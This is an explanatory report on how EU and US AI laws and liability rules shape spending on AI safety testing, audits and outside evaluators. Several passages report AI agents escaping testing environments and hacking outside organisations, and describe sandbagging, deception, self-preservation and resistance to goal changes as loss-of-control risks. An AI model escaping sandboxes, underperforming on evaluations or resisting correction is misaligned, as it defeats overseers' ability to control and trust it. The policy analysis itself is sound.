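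Renda's reply is persuasive about the economy-wide total, because a careful company already tests its products and keeps records. It is less persuasive for a small company that does neither. All the 2021 estimates also predate the Act's final text and all of the standards, so they are rough at best. A provider has to weigh the cost of complying against fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

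### The 2026 delay

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744. It delayed the high-risk duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's research service expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, according to its briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

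The Omnibus also reduced the work required. It took most machinery out of the Act's direct scope, leaving its AI safety to the separate law on machines, and narrowed the definition of a safety component. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets can now use simplified documentation, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission had also wanted to end registration for systems whose providers claim an exemption from the high-risk category. According to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the member states refused.

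The Omnibus makes testing for bias easier in one respect. Providers of high-risk systems already had a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends that basis, under the same strict conditions, to deployers and to the makers of other AI systems and models, but it expressly does not oblige them to test for bias.

The argument for the delay is that companies could not sensibly comply with the rules before the standards for meeting them were finished. The European Union cited the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, and warned that keeping the original date could raise costs significantly. A provider that built its own testing programme in early 2026 might have had to rebuild it when the standards arrived, and the extra spending on paperwork would not have made anyone safer.

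The argument against the delay is that applicants, borrowers and students go without the protections for another 16 months, even though the Act's general aims were clear enough for companies to start testing. The delay also enlarges a loophole. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies now have longer to release products before the duties begin, and a reason not to redesign them afterwards. Most software changes often, though, so the exemption may not last long.

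Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo (2026) argues this in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and adds that the Omnibus postponed the problem without fixing it.

Companies will probably delay some spending, though the effect is hard to measure. The $100,000 audit in the first section was worth buying only because it also saved $40,000 in expected fines. If no fine is possible until December 2027, the benefits for now fall to $80,000, which is less than the audit's price, so the company waits. Assurance firms that hired staff for August 2026 would then have to pay them for longer before the demand arrives, and small specialists can least afford that.

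There are some hints that buyers relaxed. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported relief among banks, which are among the most experienced buyers of assurance. Cooley urged companies not to "stand down on compliance planning", which suggests that not everyone was pressing ahead, though law firms also profit from that planning. Neither source measures spending. Some spending has probably only been delayed, because the new deadlines are fixed dates and do not depend on when the standards are ready. But companies may hold off spending until they see whether the deadlines are postponed again.

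## What do the laws on the most capable models make their developers buy?

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, but its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. These models can do many kinds of task and underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, and the AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most capable models. All these laws cover few companies, but they require some work that the high-risk rules do not, including assessments of the risk that people lose control of a model.

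### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the wording in *Article 55*.

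The article does not specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show the Commission that its own approach is adequate, so the Code is likely to influence non-signatories too.

Independent experts led the drafting of the safety and security chapter. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and ask the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones.

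The small number of providers limits how much outside work the Code can create. If fifteen developers each spent €5 million a year on outside evaluators, the total would be €75 million, less than a tenth of the gross value added of the British assurance market. They could spend far more on their own staff. If the Commission kept the threshold unchanged and many smaller companies crossed it, demand for outside evaluators might grow faster than the number of companies, because small developers are less likely to have their own specialists in biology or hacking.

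### The steps before a release

Under the Code, a developer preparing a model that is better at hacking than its last one first needs a safety framework. The framework divides each risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended company network without help. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The framework also describes the safeguards needed at each tier and estimates when the developer's models will reach it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives an unredacted copy.

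Next, the developer identifies the risks. It has to look for risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society in general, but it must always assess four in particular:

- **Weapons:** the model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.
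- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

The Code's examples of how loss of control might begin include misalignment with human intentions, deception, resistance to having goals changed, and AI that improves other AI without human direction. Adding a stop button would satisfy much of Article 14 for a hiring tool, but it isn't enough to address these risks, because the developer also has to consider whether the model might try to prevent someone from pressing it.

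The third step is to analyse each risk. The developer gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could happen and estimates how likely and how serious it would be. The tests must be reproducible, include open-ended exploration as well as fixed questions, and draw out the model's full abilities. Evaluators must also minimise the risk of sandbagging. Permitted methods include studying "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. This technique comes from alignment research, so some of that research can count towards compliance.

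The Code repeatedly requires "state of the art" methods, which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. This is more demanding than the "generally acknowledged" state of the art in the high-risk rules. However, the final estimate of a risk can be a term as vague as "moderate", even if the tests behind it are excellent.

In the fourth step, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. If they are not, it must not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced them. But the developer sets the criteria itself, and no outside body has to approve the decision before release.

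If the hacking model fails its risk assessment, the developer might train it to refuse certain requests, monitor its outputs or offer it only to vetted customers, and then assess the risks again. The developer also has to secure the model against theft, unless a more capable model is already free to download. At a minimum, the security has to be designed to withstand insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. The measures include sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to stop the model from copying itself elsewhere.

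Finally, the developer writes a model report for the AI Office explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report contains the relevant test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The samples make it harder to conceal poor testing in a summary. For its most capable models, the developer generally updates the report every six months. It publishes only a shortened version, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

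After release, the developer must monitor how people use the model and report serious incidents, within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It must also put someone in charge of each part of risk management. These duties produce a lot of documentation, most of which is useful only with test results.

### When outside evaluators are compulsory

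Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires qualified independent evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, to test the model for systemic risks unless one of two exemptions applies.

The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A company could rarely meet these conditions with its most capable model yet, but it might with a smaller, cheaper version. One weakness is that a model already on sale before the Code came out can serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it.

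The second exemption applies when the developer searches for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then explain the failure in its model report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exemption is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a developer could make its search fail by offering poor terms, and only the AI Office could object.

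Appendix 3.4 of the Code entitles evaluators to adequate access, information, time and resources. Depending on the test, access may include the model's written reasoning, its internal activations and a version with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators may also need to see relevant training data and earlier test results. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also requires adequate computing power and engineering support. These can matter as much as the fee, because a test that crashes or runs out of computing time may make a dangerous model look harmless.

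Evaluators must not depend financially on the developer, but the developer can still pay them, as in other "auditee pays" arrangements. In a market with perhaps 15 customers, a specialist firm may struggle to avoid depending on one of them.

Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. This access could be worth more to a university or non-profit group than a testing contract, because it allows research that the developer did not commission.

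### How outside evaluation became the default

The AI Office's first draft of the Code called for independent testing before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Industry then strongly opposed the idea. Soder and Oueslati (2025) defended it in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* while the third draft was under discussion. They proposed requiring outside assessment unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

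They argued that testing involves so many choices of method that a developer could easily be too lenient with its own model. EU law already requires outside checks on products such as syringes and boilers. They also argued that compulsory testing would give start-ups evidence about the large companies' models they build on. A car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up usually lacks the bargaining power to demand such evidence and has to accept the model as it is.

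Soder and Oueslati also expected a mandate to ease the shortage of evaluators, because new firms would enter the market if they could count on demand. This is plausible, but there are few customers, and evaluators need rare skills. A rushed mandate could also attract cheap, uncritical assessors, so Soder and Oueslati wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators.

The final Code is close to their proposal. It makes outside evaluation the default and uses the same four-week search as an example, but adds the exemption for similarly safe models. It has no accreditation scheme, so the developer decides who is qualified and explains the choice in its report.

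### What developers have done so far

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared developers' practices with the two appendices, using company documents and survey answers.

| Developer and model | Outside evaluators | Longest access before release | Highest level of access reported |
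|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not given | Early versions of the model |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine organisations, including METR and SecureBio | Two to three weeks | A version without safety training |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Safety filters switched off |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | A version without safety training |
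| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | Not given | Not given |

Some of this testing concerned loss of control. Both of Anthropic's evaluators looked for misalignment, such as attempts at self-preservation, and METR tested whether GPT-5 could sabotage work or replicate itself.

Outside evaluators had less access than the Code seems to envisage. The longest access period OpenAI gave was under 20 business days, and the Future of Life Institute lists no developer that let outsiders study a model's internal activations. Outside testing of OpenAI's model finished after many OpenAI staff had started using it. A model inclined to sabotage its developer's work could have done so before the evaluators reported.

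The evaluators' independence also varied. OpenAI decided what its system card included about outside findings, although METR published its full report. One of OpenAI's nine evaluators was Microsoft, a major shareholder that would probably not count as independent under the Code. Google DeepMind paid its evaluators, but its own staff rated the severity of the evaluators' findings and wrote the reports.

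The comparison dates from November 2025, nine months before enforcement began, so practice may have improved. It also can't show that the Code created the demand. Google DeepMind's testers used a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro from May 2025, two months before the Commission published the final Code. Leading developers evidently had their own reasons to pay for outside testing, and the Code may matter more for companies that would otherwise skip such testing.

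### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators and how they responded to outside safety recommendations, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers that used no outside evaluators, or gave them little access, now have to explain this to a regulator.

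If a company ignores a request, the Commission can repeat it and then fine the company for not answering. It can also evaluate the model or order changes to it. As with high-risk systems, large companies face fines of up to 3% of turnover, or €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. An outside evaluation that made such a fine one percentage point less likely would save an expected €6 million, enough under the buyer's rule to justify a substantial programme of tests.

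The Commission may also buy evaluations. Regulations that took effect on 10 August cover how it appoints independent experts to evaluate models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These experts would work for the regulator rather than the developer, which avoids the main problem with "auditee pays".

The first serious test of the rules concerns loss of control. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of testing environments. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model hacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission later asked how the companies had changed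 their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not fined either company over the incidents.

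The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that it covers them. Stanciuc reports the opposing argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports a broad reading of the Act, since its signatories agreed to manage risks during development and to use sandboxes. But the Code is a voluntary aid to compliance and cannot extend the Act. If the exemption does cover such tests, developers will have less legal reason to pay for containment during testing, when a dangerous new tendency might first appear.

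Enforcement also depends on whether the AI Office can check what developers tell it. An open letter summarised by Uuk points out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The experts who led the drafting recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. Before enforcement began, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. With so few people, the AI Office may have to rely heavily on evaluators that developers choose.

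### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are very similar, apart from Illinois's audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

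These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, assess catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such an incident can involve a model evading the control of its developer or user.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
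|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $3 million per violation |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York figures and California's reporting deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois dates, and Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI* gives the size of the Illinois fine.

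Because the laws are so alike, a developer can use much the same framework for all three. It can also reuse its system cards for many of the disclosures in Illinois, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Each new law therefore adds less paperwork than the one before. The laws encourage outside testing without requiring much of it. In Illinois, a developer's framework has to cover third-party evaluators, and its reports must disclose how much those evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer could meet the disclosure duty by reporting that they were hardly involved, though that might be embarrassing if its competitors report more involvement.

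Illinois focuses particularly on models that developers use internally. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks, normally every three months, and their frameworks must address whether a model could get around human oversight. Internal use matters because a developer may use a powerful model for months before selling it.

### What Illinois's auditors have to examine

The Illinois Act requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Wilson Sonsini and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe it as covering the Act's requirements for safety frameworks. Cooley describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act, including the company's internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes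 Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the broadest description, referring to audits "examining model risks and mitigations".

The statute calls for "an independent audit of compliance", as quoted by DLA Piper. This suggests that auditors check whether the developer has met its legal duties and do not have to test the model themselves. The narrower and broader readings of this requirement overlap. The Act requires a developer to assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and follow its own framework, so even the narrowest audit has to look at evidence about risks and safeguards. The broader reading adds duties such as incident reporting.

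Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing whether each model can help with biological weapons and withholding any that scores above 50%. A new model scores 40%, and the company releases it. The auditor can check that the test took place, that the score is genuine and that the right executive approved the release. The auditor could also recommend a better test. But the company would probably pass even if 50% was a dangerously high limit or the model had deliberately underperformed on the test. Making fewer commitments in the framework leaves a developer with less to prove to its auditor, although it must explain how it takes account of standards and best practice.

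The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee must not depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must also show the auditor unredacted material. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still pays its own auditor. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are well established for company accounts but not for frontier AI. Accountancy firms may therefore win the work more easily than small groups that specialise in testing models.

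Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Customers, insurers and journalists will be able to compare companies if the redactions leave enough detail. Cooley warns that the reports could guide regulators and serve as evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review how legal privilege applies to the audit, so some of the spending that the Act causes will go to lawyers.

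Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, because it gives private citizens no right to sue. The maximum fine of $3 million is small for companies of this size. Reducing the chance of that fine by one percentage point saves an expected $30,000, compared with €6 million in the EU example. Failing to file a required disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*. Most large developers will probably comply because the duty is clear and a breach would be embarrassing, but the fines alone give them little reason to pay for a rigorous audit.

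Federal law could still override all three state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Congress had not set a national standard when Illinois passed SB 315. New York has since opened registration for the developers its law covers. If Congress replaced the state laws with a standard that did not require audits, Illinois's audit requirement could end before the first audit takes place.

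## How does the risk of being sued turn into spending on safety?

Illinois leaves enforcement of its law on frontier developers to the state's attorney general, but people harmed by AI can already sue under older laws that don't mention AI. Lawsuits can cost a company far more than a fine. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with American states over social media and children, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Safety work that made a loss of that size one percentage point less likely would be worth $170 million to a company. The same reduction in the chance of the largest Illinois fine would be worth $30,000.

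A company worried about lawsuits can test its product, redesign it, warn its users or keep better records. Its choice depends partly on what a claimant would have to prove.

### Negligence and strict product liability

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused the harm as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test of what is reasonable, which lawyers and economists still use. In its modern form, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent:

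B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the chance of a loss, and L is the size of the loss.

Strict product liability makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful. The claimant still has to prove the defect, which can be a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. Warnings are cheap, but American courts generally don't accept one as a substitute for a safer design that the company could reasonably have used.

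Negligence and strict liability overlap in design cases. Many American courts ask whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the company took reasonable care. Under one California test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This gives developers in California good reason to record which alternative designs they considered and why they rejected them.

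It can be hard to say what would make an AI model's design safer. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model makes the choices it does. Research that found a practical fix would help claimants sue companies that had not adopted it. Liability therefore gives developers a reason to use published safety research, but a weaker reason to fund it. A developer that discovers a safer design also raises the standard to which courts may hold that developer.

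Negligence law deals with the conduct of people and companies, while product liability deals with goods. *Operational Agency* points out that AI agents fit neither well because they make their own plans. A developer can argue that it could not have foreseen what its agent would do. The paper proposes that courts examine a system's safety architecture as evidence of how careful its developers were, which would reward them for spending on safeguards.

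### What testing is worth to the company

Suppose a product has a 2% chance each year of a failure that would cost $50 million, and testing cuts the chance to 1.2%. The expected loss falls from $1 million to $600,000, so testing is worth up to $400,000 a year.

If victims always sue and win, strict liability makes the company pay for all the harm it causes, so testing that prevents $400,000 in losses is worth $400,000 to the company. If victims recover only a quarter of their losses on average, the same testing is worth only $100,000 to the company, although it still saves society $400,000.

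Negligence can create a stronger incentive. If the tests cost $300,000, a company that skips them is negligent under Hand's formula and could face the full $1 million in expected damages. A company that runs them may owe nothing, even if the product later fails, but it has little reason to do more than a court would expect. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to take precautions that courts don't yet know about, such as a new method for finding hidden goals in a model, as long as they reduce harm by more than they cost.

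### The chatbot cases

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbot was a service and that users had a constitutional right to receive its speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

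These rulings let the case continue but did not decide who was at fault. Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. The terms are confidential, so other companies can't use them to work out how much better testing would have saved.

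Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges unsafe design and failure to warn, each under both negligence and strict liability. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It argues that the chatbot urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

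The Raine case is now part of a coordinated group in San Francisco, under the court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The group grew from 12 cases in February 2026 to 33 in December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. If the courts agree, the families could lose their strict liability claims, though they could still argue negligence. OpenAI may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from claims over content others post. The families' lawyers concentrate on the chatbot's design partly to avoid that defence.

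Both companies have changed their products. When the Raines sued, OpenAI promised stronger safeguards in long conversations and easier access to emergency services (Fortune, 2025), and it introduced parental controls the following month. Character.AI said in 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but the companies were also getting a lot of bad publicity and facing questions from a regulator. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, asked both companies and five others how they evaluated the safety of companion chatbots.

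Fortune (2025) reported that the inquiry covered how companies limited harm to children and what they told parents. The inquiry would therefore have given both companies a reason to act even if nobody had sued.

Most of these changes are ordinary product safety work. The exception may be work on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which the families allege is part of ChatGPT's design. Alignment researchers study sycophancy because training a model to win users' approval can teach it to please people rather than help them. A company facing 33 lawsuits has a financial reason to understand this problem, though it could also settle the cases and restrict who uses the product.

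### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law puts similar pressure on companies that sell hiring software. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had helped reject him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In June 2026, federal judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's discrimination laws. She also let Mobley pursue a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The case is still a proposed class action, and Workday denies wrongdoing (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

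The Workday case matters because few rejected applicants could afford to sue alone, even if they knew that software had played a part. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's tools. If 100 million people each recovered $10, the total would be $1 billion. A class action can therefore make the company pay for some of the harm that the buyer's rule leaves out.

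Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. It describes this as part of an existing programme, so the statement is not evidence that the lawsuit led to more testing. California has since strengthened the incentive to test. Under its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, a company's bias testing, or lack of it, is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. The quality of the testing and the company's response to the results are also relevant, so a poor test may offer little protection.

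### Lawsuits over safety claims

Regulators can also pursue a company for overstating how safe its product is. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

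The investigation could create paid assurance work directly. The FTC has often settled privacy cases with orders that require years of outside assessments. Its 2011 order against Google, for example, required an independent privacy audit every two years for 20 years. A similar order on AI safety could give auditors steady work, although its value would depend on what the FTC told them to examine.

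Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, and Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states cite OpenAI's own disclosures about the Hugging Face hack, and Iowa also makes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

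The states also accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. This is one of the few cases where liability could directly affect research funding. If the accusation succeeds, developers will have a reason to keep such promises, but their lawyers may advise them not to make any. A company can likewise avoid deceiving customers with other safety claims by testing more or by promising less. State laws limit how little large developers can promise by requiring them to publish safety frameworks.

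### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, which settles in the EU the question that OpenAI is contesting in San Francisco. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect causes death, injury, property damage or loss of personal data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so the directive could cover claims like those against chatbot companies.

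Three of its rules give companies a reason to test and keep records:

- **Disclosure:** once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Complexity:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or its causal link to the harm is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.
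- **Updates:** a company can be liable for defects that arise after sale while it still controls the software, including through a missing security update.

A court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. The AI Act's high-risk duties could count as such requirements, but they have been postponed to December 2027, which weakens the link between the Act and liability for now.

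Companies can defend themselves by showing that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes this defence. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company knew. Each published method for detecting deception in a model therefore makes the defence harder to use, which gives developers a reason to follow alignment research closely.

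EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In December 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so. If a country is late, claimants there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, so the pressure may come later in some countries than in others.

The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a rejected job applicant cannot sue under it. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of these claims by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still fall under 27 sets of national rules, which makes it harder for a company to know how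 much testing would protect it.

### Why records can help or hurt

Records of testing are often the best evidence that a company took care. The legal commentary *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) argues that companies with robust, documented safety testing will be in a materially better position in court. It also predicts that the families suing OpenAI will demand internal evaluations, red-teaming records and any documents that mention known risks.

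A test report can help either side in a lawsuit. Suppose an evaluation finds that a chatbot's safeguards weaken after two hours of conversation. If the company fixes the problem and tests again, the report is evidence of care. But if it releases the chatbot unchanged, the report shows that it knew about the danger, and may persuade a jury to punish it by awarding punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation. A company without the report could say that it did not know. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a case over a shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

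Avoiding tests is legally risky, because a court can also find a company negligent for failing to look for problems. But the possibility that results will be used against them in court may still affect how companies test. They may choose narrow tests that they expect to pass, avoid writing down worrying results, or have lawyers commission the work so that legal privilege keeps the findings confidential, which makes them of little use to outside researchers.

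Fixing a product can create evidence too. American federal courts generally don't let claimants use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier version was defective, so as not to discourage repairs. California's equivalent rule does not apply to strict product liability. The families in San Francisco may therefore be able to use OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence that a safer design was already possible. The company still has good reason to add safeguards, because leaving the product unchanged would invite more claims.

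Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for safety researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. This would encourage people to look for problems while leaving the developer responsible for them. They warn against making the protection so broad that victims have nobody to sue.

### When the damage is more than the company can pay

Suppose an AI system has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year. A developer with $20 billion of assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2 million a year.

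A company is "judgment-proof" to the extent that it cannot pay for the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such companies tend to take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. A negligence rule can work better than strict liability when a company's assets fall only somewhat short of the harm, because the company can avoid liability altogether by meeting the standard of care.

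With a catastrophe of this size, a developer that considered only its legal exposure would not have enough reason to fund safety research under either strict liability or negligence. Suppose a $10 million research programme would halve the chance of disaster, saving society an expected $50 million. Under strict liability, it would save the developer an expected $1 million. Under negligence, paying for the programme might remove the developer's liability entirely, but that is worth only $2 million. Compulsory insurance could raise the amount available to victims, but probably not to $1 trillion.

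Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The award would make the company pay for the risk it took, while it still had the money to do so. Courts normally require proof of malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, but Weil would drop that requirement.

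In the example, the developer ignores $98 million of the expected social loss each year. If near misses have a 1% yearly chance, an award of $9.8 billion after each one would fill the gap:

1% × $9.8 billion = $98 million

The $10 million research programme would now be well worth its cost, if it also made near misses less likely. But the method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the yearly chance of a near miss were 0.1%, the award would have to be $98 billion, nearly five times what the company owns. The method would also fail if a system behaved well until it caused a disaster, which is one of alignment researchers' main worries.

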